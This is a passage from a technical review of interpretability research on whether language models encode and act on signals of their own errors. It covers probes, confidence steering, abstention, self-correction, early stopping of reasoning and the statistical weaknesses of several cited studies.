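Liu's test gives the clearest null result because it was large and the pushes changed many answers. Liu calculates that if the true effect were at least 2.5 points, the probability of getting 29 results near zero would be below 10⁻¹⁵. The calculation treats the 29 tests as independent, but they used the same questions and closely related directions, so it greatly overstates the strength of the evidence.

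The result from Nwadike and colleagues also rules out a large gain, but only for a tiny model with one skill. Kirin's result is compatible with a gain of several points. The range for Miglani and colleagues is somewhat too wide because it doesn't account for both sets of results coming from the same 30 tasks, but no reasonable calculation could exclude a useful improvement. Basu and colleagues did find an effect, but their range covers only hazards and would not reveal a rise in false alarms.

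Steering how a model reasons has sometimes worked better. Nwadike and colleagues cite studies by Chen and colleagues (2025) and Zhuang and colleagues (2026) in which steering raised accuracy by changing how much a model reflected or switched between approaches. Kirin cites Sun and colleagues (2026), who steered models along the paths their hidden states follow during reasoning and reported gains on long problems. This kind of steering doesn't have to contain the right answer. A model that has already found a good approach may only need to stop abandoning it, and the same steering could help on many questions.

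## When do models act on their own signals of error?

A model can act on a signal of error without correcting the error. It can decline a question, reject an answer it has already given, or stop and start again. These reactions require less information than finding the right answer, so a signal might still cause them even if steering with it doesn't correct the model's answers.

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied how models decide whether to answer a question or abstain. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model with 671 billion parameters and a Qwen model with 80 billion. They left Llama 3.1 70B out of the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

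### An option to abstain

The researchers used 1,000 difficult factual questions with four possible answers each, in four phases:

1. The model chooses an answer and has no way to abstain. The researchers record the probability of its choice, rescaled to match its actual accuracy more closely. In a separate run, they show the model its answer and ask it to rate its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".
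2. The model sees the same questions with abstention as a fifth option. The prompt warns that some questions may have no correct answer, although all of them do.
3. The researchers repeat phase 2 on Gemma while steering its confidence.
4. They tell the model to abstain when its confidence is below a threshold, which they vary from 0 to 100%.

The models couldn't abstain in phase 1, so their confidence in that phase can't reflect a decision to abstain. That confidence still predicted abstention in phase 2 for all four models. For GPT-4o, it was a much better predictor than the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant Wikipedia text, but it left most of the variation unexplained. On a scale from 0 (no better than a constant guess) to 1 (a perfect fit), confidence alone scored 0.106 and difficulty alone 0.019.

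The models also differed in how much confidence they needed before answering. Gemma abstained on 27% of questions and DeepSeek on 82%. According to the fitted curves, Gemma was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of 38%, and DeepSeek at 74%. (The paper gives 77% for GPT-4o, but the coefficients it lists for confidence alone imply 56%.) This resembles the explanation of how models respond to made-up names, in which they use the same signal but start from different default levels of refusal.

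In phase 4, models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they followed the instruction only loosely. A model that is 80% confident should switch to abstaining when the threshold passes 80%, but at that confidence GPT-4o already abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%, Gemma at 54% and DeepSeek at 76%. Gemma's result comes from a favourable prompt. Gemma largely failed to follow the original instruction, so the researchers tried 20 rewordings and kept the one that made it abstain most often at a threshold of 100%.

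### Steering Gemma's confidence

Only phase 3 changed the hidden state directly. For each question, Kumaran and colleagues calculated a margin:

m = (probability of the best answer) − (probability of abstaining)

They picked 25 questions with a high margin and 25 with a low one, all of which Gemma had answered correctly. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states at the last token of the prompt. They scaled it to between 1.5% and 6% of the hidden state's usual length, well below the strongest steering in the two Gemma studies of made-up names.

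On 500 new questions, Gemma abstained about 28% of the time without a push. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. (Both figures are averages over pushes at layers 30 to 40 of the network's 62.)

Kumaran and colleagues report no comparison with random directions, which would be a useful control. But general damage to the hidden state would not easily explain why pushing it in opposite directions had opposite effects, 60 points apart. The experiment is therefore good evidence that this direction affects whether Gemma abstains, but it is less clear that the direction represents confidence.

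### Does the mediation analysis restate the outcome?

The researchers attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence, based on a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate quantity. For that quantity, they used the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining, which equals the change in m.

Gemma always chose its most probable option in this experiment, so it abstained whenever m was below zero. A push could therefore change whether it abstained only by changing the sign of m. The mediation analysis would then show a large "confidence" effect even if the push only raised the probability of the fifth option.

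Suppose the four answers have probabilities of 0.40, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, and abstaining has 0.30. A push doubles the weight on abstaining and does nothing else. After rescaling to a total of 1, abstaining has 0.46 and the best answer has 0.31, so the model abstains. The best answer's margin over abstaining falls from 0.10 to −0.15. In the analysis, this would count as a shift in confidence, but the best answer still has 57% of the probability shared among the four answers, as it did before the push.

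For the same reason, the correlation of −0.89 between confidence in the best answer and confidence in abstaining isn't surprising, since probabilities that add up to 1 tend to move in opposite directions. The regression also leaves out each question's starting margin, so it can't reconstruct Gemma's decisions perfectly, and the 67% doesn't mean that a third of the effect bypassed m.

The steering vector has a milder version of this problem. In the high-margin group, Gemma's average confidence was 0.64 in the best answer and 0.12 in abstaining, while in the low-margin group it was 0.29 and 0.27. Confidence in the best answer accounted for 0.35 of the 0.50 difference in margin, and confidence in abstaining accounted for the other 0.15. Gemma answered every question in both groups, so the vector doesn't simply compare answering with abstaining, but Gemma came very close to abstaining in the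 low-margin group.

The researchers checked whether difficulty could explain the mediation result, and the mediated share rose slightly, to 71%. This rules out the objection that easy questions both respond more to steering and produce fewer abstentions, but it doesn't address the overlap with the outcome. To do that, they could build the vector from phase 1, where the model had no option to abstain, or measure the best answer's share among the four real answers. They used the second measure to compare phases 1 and 2 but don't report it for the steered runs. Without that result, we can't tell whether steering made Gemma less sure of its answers or just more inclined to abstain.

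### Doubt that is only loosely tied to error

Even if the push did change Gemma's confidence, that confidence poorly predicted whether its answers were wrong. Its phase 1 probabilities distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.63, and its ratings in words had an AUROC of only 0.53. Yet the ratings predicted abstention at least as well as the probabilities did.

A probe trained to predict correctness from Gemma's hidden states reached 0.59. Once the researchers controlled for both confidence measures, the probe's remaining signal predicted abstention no better than chance. So they found no evidence that Gemma uses a more accurate internal signal of its errors when deciding whether to answer.

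Gemma's accuracy under steering is consistent with this. It was right on 59.2% of the questions it answered under the strongest steering toward low confidence, and on 53.7% under the strongest steering toward high confidence, when it answered nearly all of them. If steering changed only whether Gemma answered, it would have been right on about 51% of the questions that it declined under low-confidence steering but answered under high-confidence steering, so it was abstaining on many questions that it could get right.

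Something in the hidden state besides confidence also seems to matter for abstention. Hidden states from phase 1 predicted abstention in phase 2 with an AUROC of 0.77 after the researchers controlled for both confidence measures. Adding the full set of answer probabilities to the controls lowered this only to 0.75. Kumaran and colleagues don't know what this extra information is.

### Judging an answer after giving it

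*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from the same group, examines what happens after a model has answered. Gemma 3 27B gave short answers to 7,227 trivia questions. The researchers then showed the model each of its answers, asked whether the answer was correct, and asked again for the correct answer.

Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. The answers it rejected were usually wrong, but it missed most of its errors. It did act on its rejections, changing 97% of the wrong answers it had rejected, compared with 27% of those it had endorsed. In both cases, about a third of the new answers were right.

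Overall, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%, which cut the number of errors by about 15%. This is better than most of the attempts to correct answers by steering. By contrast, according to the paper's summary of Huang and colleagues (2024), asking models to review their own reasoning failed to correct errors and sometimes lowered accuracy.

However, the gain could come partly from reasoning. Only the prompt for the first answer forbade it, and Gemma's second answers often contained some. The gain can't come from a lucky new sample, because Gemma always chose its most probable next token. A fairer comparison would let Gemma answer each question again with reasoning allowed, but without seeing its first answer.

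The researchers also tested whether Gemma could reject wrong answers that it hadn't written. On 1,929 of the questions, it endorsed 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of easier ones and 2% of answers from unrelated subjects. Gemma's own errors should be harder for it to reject because it had already assigned them a higher probability than the alternatives, so the 59% needn't mean that it favours its own work.

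The signal behind these judgements therefore also works on answers written by others. It seems to reflect how well an answer fits a question, which falls short of representing that the model itself made a mistake.

### What the probe after the answer predicts

In the checking prompt, a line break comes after the answer and before the request to verify it. The hidden state at this newline token can contain information from the question and the answer, but not from the request. *How Do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, an earlier 2026 paper by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, found that models store information there that they later use to rate their confidence.

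A linear probe on the hidden state at the newline predicted Gemma's verdict on its wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the best combination of the answer's token probabilities and Gemma's stated confidence. The verdict thus seems to be largely determined before Gemma processes the request for it.

But the label here is Gemma's verdict on each answer, not whether the answer was right. Every answer in this comparison was wrong, so the probe could only be separating the errors Gemma would reject from those it would accept. Even a probe that predicted the verdicts perfectly would miss the 68% of errors that Gemma misses. Across all the answers, the probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict and at 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

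The answer's token probabilities and Gemma's stated confidence are both better signals of error than its yes-or-no verdicts. The verdicts have an AUROC of about 0.65, by the same calculation as for Qwen's hazard reports, compared with 0.76 for the token probabilities and 0.74 for the stated confidence. Part of the gap arises because yes-or-no verdicts can't rank answers within the yes group or the no group.

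Kumaran and colleagues trained a different probe to predict whether a revision would succeed. On the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, this probe reached an AUROC of 0.614, while the confidence measures were at chance. They draw a stronger conclusion from this result, that the newline state encodes whether Gemma has the knowledge to fix its mistake.

An AUROC of 0.614 is weak support for that. A classifier that used only words and text lengths reached 0.585 at predicting whether the second answer was right, though possibly on a different set of answers. The researchers also controlled for how often Gemma answered each question correctly in 20 samples, and the newline still improved the predictions. But the baseline already had an AUROC of 0.915, so this test can't have been limited to the 856 hard cases, where the confidence measures were no better than guessing.

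Predictions were much better, at 0.81 to 0.86, when Gemma replaced GPT-4o's wrong answers. Gemma could already answer most of those questions correctly, so a probe could do well by detecting which questions are easy for Gemma. There is still little evidence that Gemma can identify which of its own mistakes it could fix.

### Which tokens the verdict depends on

To test whether Gemma uses the newline state, the researchers replaced the answer's tokens with an uninformative average. This lowered d′ from 1.17 to 0.09. Here d′ compares how often Gemma endorsed right and wrong answers, and it is zero when the rates are equal. They then restored the original hidden state at one token and one layer at a time. In a separate experiment, they left the answer intact and replaced the hidden state at one token with an average.

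| Token | Best d′ after restoring its state | Effect of removing only its information |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the answer | 1.23 (layer 15) | d′ falls as low as −0.21 (layer 22) |
| Newline after the answer | 0.89 (layer 30) | None |
| Token after the newline | No recovery | None |
| Nine tokens after the newline | No recovery | None |
| Last token of the prompt | 1.25 (layer 35) | d′ falls to about 0 (layers 40 to 60) |

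Probes could decode the coming verdict from the tokens after the newline, but restoring those tokens' states didn't help Gemma recover at any layer. The signal was clearly decodable in one place while Gemma relied on information from another. Restoring the state of the last prompt token did help, but that result is less informative because Gemma computes its verdict directly from that state.

Restoring the newline recovered about 74% of the lost d′, but removing only the newline's information made no difference, apparently because the same information is also available at the last token of the answer. At layer 27, removing the information at that token lowered d′ to 0.82, and removing it at the newline as well lowered d′ to 0.31. Testing removal only at the newline might therefore have suggested that Gemma never uses the information there. Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern.

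These experiments replaced whole hidden states, so they don't show what information the newline carries. It could carry a judgement that the answer fits the question badly, or a copy of the answer that later layers then evaluate. Restoring the newline's hidden state would help in either case. Kumaran and colleagues treat the newline as a cleaner place to study the judgement because it isn't part of the answer, but attention can easily copy the answer there.

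### Can a model doubt its own best guess?

Kumaran and colleagues interpret their results using a distinction from neuroscience. In a first-order system, the evidence that selects an answer also determines confidence in it. For a language model, that evidence would be the token probabilities. In a second-order system, confidence also depends on a partly separate evaluation, which can conflict with the choice.

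They argue that a first-order system can't detect its own errors because it always gives the most support to the answer it chose. This is true in the sense that a system that chooses its most probable answer can't also consider another answer more likely. With only two possible answers, it also can't consider its choice more likely wrong than right, since the choice has a probability of at least 50%.

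The argument fails when there are more than two answers. Suppose five answers have probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The system chooses the first, which is 70% likely to be wrong if the probabilities are accurate. A rule that rejects any answer with a probability below 0.50 would flag this choice without a separate evaluation. Such a rule could work, since token probabilities predicted Gemma's errors with an AUROC of 0.76 in the study.

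A first-order system can even find a better answer later when answers have several tokens. Suppose a model gives the first token "New" a probability of 0.6 and "Boston" 0.4, and "New" is equally likely to continue as "York" or "Orleans". "Boston" is then the most probable complete answer, at 0.4 compared with 0.3 each for "New York" and "New Orleans". A model that chooses the most probable token at each step will start with "New", but it could detect the mistake later by comparing complete answers using the same probabilities.

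The better evidence for a second-order signal comes from Gemma's wrong answers. Average token probability barely predicted which of them Gemma would reject, while Gemma's stated confidence predicted this with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.74, depending on the analysis. Gemma's verdict therefore depends on something that the average doesn't capture.

This signal need not be separate from the process that produced the answer. Averaging token probabilities can hide doubt. If a model gives the first token of a name a probability of 0.3 and is then certain of the next two, the average (calculated on logarithms, as in the study) is 0.67 per token. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.67 would get the same score, although the model was much surer of it. The average also leaves out how close the second-best answer came. Stated confidence unsurprisingly predicts the verdict too, because the two prompts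 are nearly the same question.

The paper says that its results rule out a first-order account. In the abstention study, stated confidence again improved the predictions, but Kumaran and colleagues said more cautiously that this pattern fits a second-order account without establishing it. The more cautious reading suits both sets of results.

### Cues that reveal an error without knowing the answer

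A model may detect a mistake with a check that has little to do with whether the answer is true. Bertolazzi and colleagues (2025) studied how models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters detect errors that researchers had inserted into arithmetic solutions. According to Kumaran and colleagues' summary, the models relied on attention heads that compared the digits as written, before higher layers had finished the arithmetic. Such a check could detect a final answer that differs from the number in the working, but it would miss a wrong number that appears in both places.

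*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which five models explained everyday and technical topics while the researchers strengthened an unrelated sparse autoencoder feature throughout each response. In one case, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while strengthening a feature for body positions. The model began writing about standing, sitting and lying, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and returned to probability. Its second attempt was much better but included a stray reference to optics.

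With steering, Llama 3.3 70B started again in 7.4% of its responses, and its last attempt was better than its first in 3.8%. The smaller models improved this way in less than 1% of responses. Without steering, none of 7,892 responses contained a restart.

This behaviour comes closer than abstention to using a signal as a sign of error, because the model explicitly retracts what it has written. McKenzie and colleagues looked for the signal by comparing responses paired with their own questions to responses paired with mismatched ones, and found 26 features that differed between the two. Setting all 26 to zero during steering reduced restarts from 7.4% to 5.5% and successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting similarly active random features to zero did not reduce successful restarts.

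The features therefore seem to contribute to the behaviour, but most restarts happened without them. Only about half of the 26 were more active on mismatched responses, so the set isn't a pure detector of off-topic text. The error is also much easier to notice than a wrong fact, because the stray sentences about body positions are already in the text and the model only needs to know what the question was about.

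The difference between the models may not be due to size. McKenzie and colleagues steered Llama 3.3 70B at a point about 41% of the way through its layers, and the other models between 48% and 62% of the way through, so Llama, the largest model, had a greater share of its layers left in which to recover. They acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of size, design and training.

Telling Llama 3.3 70B to stop if it noticed itself going off topic raised its restart rate from 7.4% to 31.7%, but only about half of the restarts led to an improvement, as before. Training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of self-correction also made it restart more often, but the proportion of restarts that helped stayed the same.

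Models trained to reason at length often go back and try another approach. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that these models may have learned to act on the kind of signal found at the newline. They cite Ward and colleagues (2025), whose paper *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* argues that such training repurposes representations the base model already has. Kumaran and colleagues did not test any reasoning models, so the link to the newline signal is still a hypothesis.

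## What can be done with an error signal that the model leaves unused?

A separate program can act on a probe's reading even when the model does not. Toy network A, for example, does not use e, the number that marks whether its guess is right. A program that read e and reversed the guesses marked wrong would get every answer right. So if a model combined with a probe makes fewer errors than the model alone, the signal must be informative, but the model isn't necessarily using it.

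### Withholding flagged answers

In selective answering, the program shows an answer only if the probe's error score is below a cut-off. Coverage is the share of questions that still get an answer, and a false alarm is a right answer that the program withholds. Suppose a model gets 700 of 1,000 questions right:

| Cut-off | Errors withheld (of 300) | False alarms (of 700) | Coverage | Accuracy of answers shown |
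|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 100% | 70% |
| High | 180 | 70 | 75% | 84% |
| Low | 240 | 210 | 55% | 89% |

Moving from the high cut-off to the low one withholds 60 more errors but also 140 more correct answers. That is worthwhile only if an error does more than 2.3 times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

False alarms become a bigger problem as models improve. If a better model got 950 of 1,000 questions right and the probe still flagged 60% of errors and 10% of right answers, the program would withhold 30 errors and 95 right answers. Accuracy on the remaining answers would rise from 95% to 97.7%, but about three quarters of the withheld answers would be right.

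Kirin tested selective answering on Ouro-RLTT. Of the 70% of answers that a probe ranked highest, 92.6% were right, compared with 88.4% when the ranking used only surface features. When 95% of answers were kept, the difference was within noise. This probe had access to the reasoning right up to the final answer. Kirin also tested a probe limited to reasoning that had not yet stated an answer. It added nothing measurable to a baseline that checked whether other sampled answers agreed. Checking agreement requires several runs of the model, though, so a probe could still need less computation. Even Liu's weak probe helped to decide which answers to withhold.

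### Asking again only where the probe fires

Withholding an answer leaves the user with nothing, so a program might prompt the model to try again instead. In *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025) first gave Gemma 2 2B-it three-digit sums such as 327 + 471 and recorded the hidden state at the equals sign. In the last layers, probes predicted the first digit of Gemma's answer with over 90% accuracy. Other probes predicted the first digit of the right answer about as well, although Gemma got half of these sums wrong. Linear classifiers with separate weights for each digit were this accurate, but a probe that placed all ten digits along one line was not, apparently because the digits lie roughly on a circle in the hidden states.

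At layer 5, probes could already read the numbers to be added but could not yet predict the sum well, which suggests that the probes were not doing the addition themselves. Sun and colleagues conclude that the later hidden states probably contain partial, noisy information about the right answer, which the probes refine.

They then trained an error detector on simple sums and applied it to 685 addition steps in Gemma's solutions to GSM8K problems. The detector was a small neural network, not a linear probe. It flagged 200 steps, of which 178 were wrong. After each flagged step, the program added a remark such as "That step looks suspicious" and had Gemma redo the calculation. With the best wording, Gemma corrected 21 of the 178 errors and kept all 22 answers that were already right. With a more forceful remark, it corrected 16 errors and changed one right answer to a wrong one.

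Roughly half of the 685 steps were wrong, and Gemma corrected only about 6% of them. The paper's introduction gives the figure as up to 11% of the wrong steps, but that is the share of flagged errors that Gemma corrected.

Sun and colleagues don't report what happens if Gemma redoes every step, so we can't tell how much the detector helped. None of the 22 right answers changed under the best wording, but the true rate of turning right answers wrong could still be 10%. At that rate, redoing everything would spoil about 34 right answers and might correct about 40 wrong ones, so choosing which steps to redo would matter a lot. For addition, a calculator would be a better checker. The method would be more useful for steps that no simple program can check, but it is less certain to work there.

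### Stopping once an answer looks right

Models trained to reason at length often find the right answer and then keep checking it. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, used a probe to stop this checking early. They split the reasoning of R1-Distill-Llama-8B at expressions such as "wait" and "alternatively", and had another model mark each intermediate answer as right or wrong. The probe used the last layer's hidden state to estimate the probability that the latest answer was right. They stopped the reasoning at the first answer whose estimated probability passed a threshold.

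On the MATH dataset of competition problems, the model got 88.6% right without early stopping. A threshold of 0.9 gave the same accuracy with 19% fewer tokens, and 0.85 gave 88.2% with 24% fewer. A threshold of 0.8 gave 87.4%, compared with about 82.5% for a rule that stopped after a fixed number of answers and used about as many tokens. The probe therefore helped the program choose when to stop. The researchers varied the threshold on the test problems, so a threshold chosen in advance might do slightly worse.

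A threshold like this works only if the probe's scores are accurate as probabilities, which a high AUROC does not ensure. On AIME, a set of harder competition problems, the MATH probe's AUROC was 0.76, only 0.04 below that of a probe trained on AIME. But its calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of correct answers, was 0.28, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. A threshold that is safe on MATH could therefore make the model stop too early or too late on AIME.

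The saved tokens don't establish Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that the model encodes whether its answers are right but fails to use this information. The model does eventually stop, and it might be using the same signal with a stricter threshold. Its training may also have encouraged it to check answers even when the signal indicates that they are right. A better test would change the signal at the end of an intermediate answer and measure how often the model continues with "wait".

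The last layer would be a poor place for that test because, as Nwadike and colleagues point out, the model has already finished most of its computation for the token by then. The timing doesn't matter to an outside program that only has to decide whether to stop.

### Letting the probe set the strength of a push

A probe can also control steering. Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, trained linear probes to predict a model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability it gives to the right label. Their method, MERA, leaves a hidden state alone if its predicted error, w·h, is at or below a threshold α. Otherwise, it adds the smallest vector that brings the prediction down to α:

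v = [(α − w·h)/(w·w)] w

Suppose α is 0.4 and w·w is 0.01. A hidden state with a predicted error of 0.7 gets a push of −30w, which lowers the prediction by 30 × 0.01 = 0.3. A state at 0.5 gets only −10w, and a state at 0.3 gets no push. (The paper also gives a formula for the strength that takes the larger of zero and the fraction above. This must be a slip, since it gives zero exactly when a push is needed.)

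To choose α, the researchers tried ten values on a separate set of labelled examples. They accepted a value only if it raised accuracy by more than

√[ln(2K/δ)/(2N)],

where K is the number of values tried, N is the number of examples and δ is the accepted risk of a false improvement. With ten values, a risk of 1% and 250 examples, the gain would have to exceed 12 percentage points. If no value passes, MERA does not steer at all. This is what "abstention" means in the paper's subtitle, and the model still answers every question.

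Hedström and colleagues tested MERA on six models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. They report improvements as the share of errors removed, so a rise in accuracy from 60% to 80% counts as 50%. On a yes-or-no task, MERA removed 15% to 53% of errors when the researchers compared the label probabilities at the end of the prompt. When they looked for the label in the generated text instead, four of the six models showed no gain. On four-option exam questions from the MMLU benchmark, MERA brought no gain in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question set.

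This contrast fits the earlier argument that correction is easier with two options. A push can also help on two-option tasks by correcting a general bias towards one label, which requires no information about individual errors. On spam detection, when answers were taken from the label probabilities, a fixed push along a probe's weights removed 88% of the errors of Llama 3.2 1B's base version, and MERA removed 87%. With generated text, the fixed push reduced accuracy to zero, while MERA removed 71% of errors. Adjusting the push may therefore matter more for avoiding damage than for finding the right answer.

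### Pushing towards "I don't know"

Sadeghi and Becker used steering to make models abstain. They gave the three models from their steering experiments 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions about well-known and obscure subjects, and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, they recorded the model's default answer and five sampled answers. When none of the six answers was right, they called the error uncertain if at most two samples repeated the default answer and confident if at least four did.

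The steering vector was the difference in mean activations between questions where none of the six answers was right and questions where at least one was. Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention on uncertain errors by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma, but on confident errors by only 5, 4 and 2 points. A random push with the same side effects raised abstention on uncertain errors by 7, 9 and 1 points, so the direction mattered. But stronger random pushes also affected uncertain errors much more than confident ones, which suggests that uncertain answers are generally easy to change.

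These percentages make the harm look smaller than it was, because the models had more right answers than uncertain errors. The table gives the numbers of questions instead. It also includes two versions in which the researchers applied the push only to flagged questions. One flagged them with a probe, and the other with the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens.

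| Model | Push on every question | Push where the probe fires | Push where entropy is high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80 errors withdrawn, 63 right answers lost | 52 and 21 | 72 and 29 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37 and 14 | 31 and 4 | 28 and 6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 60 and 5 | 57 and 4 | 59 and 4 |

Before the experiment, Sadeghi and Becker decided that selective pushing should keep at least 80% of the gain on uncertain errors while losing at most half as many right answers. The probe met this standard only in Qwen. In Llama it gave up too much of the gain, and in Gemma it saved just one right answer. Entropy met the standard only in Llama. Neither way of choosing questions was better overall, but entropy doesn't require access to hidden states.

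The probe version increased abstention on uncertain errors more than a weaker push on every question did, in all three models, when both lost the same number of right answers. The increase was 29 points with the probe against 25 without it in Llama, 25 against 12 in Qwen, and 17 against 15 in Gemma.

Pushing towards "unknown" rarely led to a right answer. In 139 cases across the three models, the default answer was wrong but at least one sampled answer was right. The push corrected about 10 of these errors, and a random push corrected about 9.

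The labels also limit what the experiment shows about error signals. Abstentions made up 82% of the questions labelled "unknown" for Llama, 92% for Qwen and 68% for Gemma. The steering vector therefore mostly separates questions that a model will decline from questions that it will answer correctly. Steering with such a vector is likely to produce abstention even if the model doesn't recognize its errors. A better test would use a vector calculated with only wrong answers in the "unknown" group.

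### Training the model to respond to its doubt

Researchers can train the model to respond to an error signal instead of adding an outside program. Kumaran and colleagues had evidence that Gemma 3 27B already abstains partly based on its confidence, and training might create or strengthen this link in other models. In *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026) tried this with six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. Their signal was the average log-probability of the tokens in a model's answer, which predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.86. This signal comes from the model's outputs, so the experiment doesn't show that training can connect a hidden-state probe's signal to behaviour.

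They calculated this confidence once for each of 700 training questions. For the questions with the lowest confidence, they trained the model to reply "I'm not sure." For the rest, they trained it to repeat its own answer, right or wrong. The method didn't use an answer key.

After training that included abstentions, Llama 3.1 8B answered only 38% of new questions about different people and things, but the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 44.5% to 16.4%. If the untrained model answered every question, training reduced the number of wrong answers per 100 questions from about 45 to 6 and the number of right ones from about 55 to 32. Training the model on its own answers without any abstentions did not help, so the gain came from learning when to abstain.

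Training on correctness labels instead of confidence produced similar results, with overlapping margins of error for all six models. The main weakness of the confidence method is that it trains the model to repeat its confident errors. Asaria and colleagues report that such errors made up 36% of all test questions. That figure must come from a much looser threshold, since wrong answers of any kind made up at most about 7% of questions at the coverages in their main comparison.

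#### Does the trained model represent its errors?

The trained model may not have learned to respond to its own mistakes, although its behaviour is new. The researchers measured confidence after the model had written an answer, but the trained model has to say "I'm not sure" before it answers. It must therefore predict from the question whether it would be unsure, and it could do this by recognising obscure names.

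On Dretske's account, what a state represents also depends on the reason for the connection. Training on correctness labels strengthens internal states that accompany errors, so those states could come to represent error. Training on confidence strengthens states that accompany low confidence, even when the answer is right, so the same states might represent doubt instead. Models trained in these two ways could behave almost identically and still represent different things.

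To find out whether the trained model uses a candidate signal, researchers could erase the signal and check whether the model abstains less on questions it would get wrong. They would need to repeat the test on the original model. If erasure affected only the trained model, that would mean training had taught the model to use the signal, and there would still be no grounds for saying that the original model represents its errors.

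#### Is the signal still reliable after training?

Asaria and colleagues don't report how well confidence predicts errors after training. Training probably changes this, for two reasons. First, it alters the hidden states, so a probe fitted beforehand may no longer give accurate scores. Second, the trained model withholds many of its low-confidence answers, and the remaining answers have more similar scores, which makes it harder to rank the right ones above the wrong ones. Anyone who keeps using a probe should therefore retest it on the trained model and perhaps refit it.

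Other kinds of training may make errors easier to detect with a probe. Zhang and colleagues found that a probe predicted the correctness of final answers on MATH much better for R1-Distill-Llama-8B than for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model but no training in long reasoning. But they fitted a separate probe to each model, so the comparison doesn't show how an existing probe would perform after such training. The longer reasoning may also contain clues that a short solution lacks, such as whether several attempts reached the same answer.
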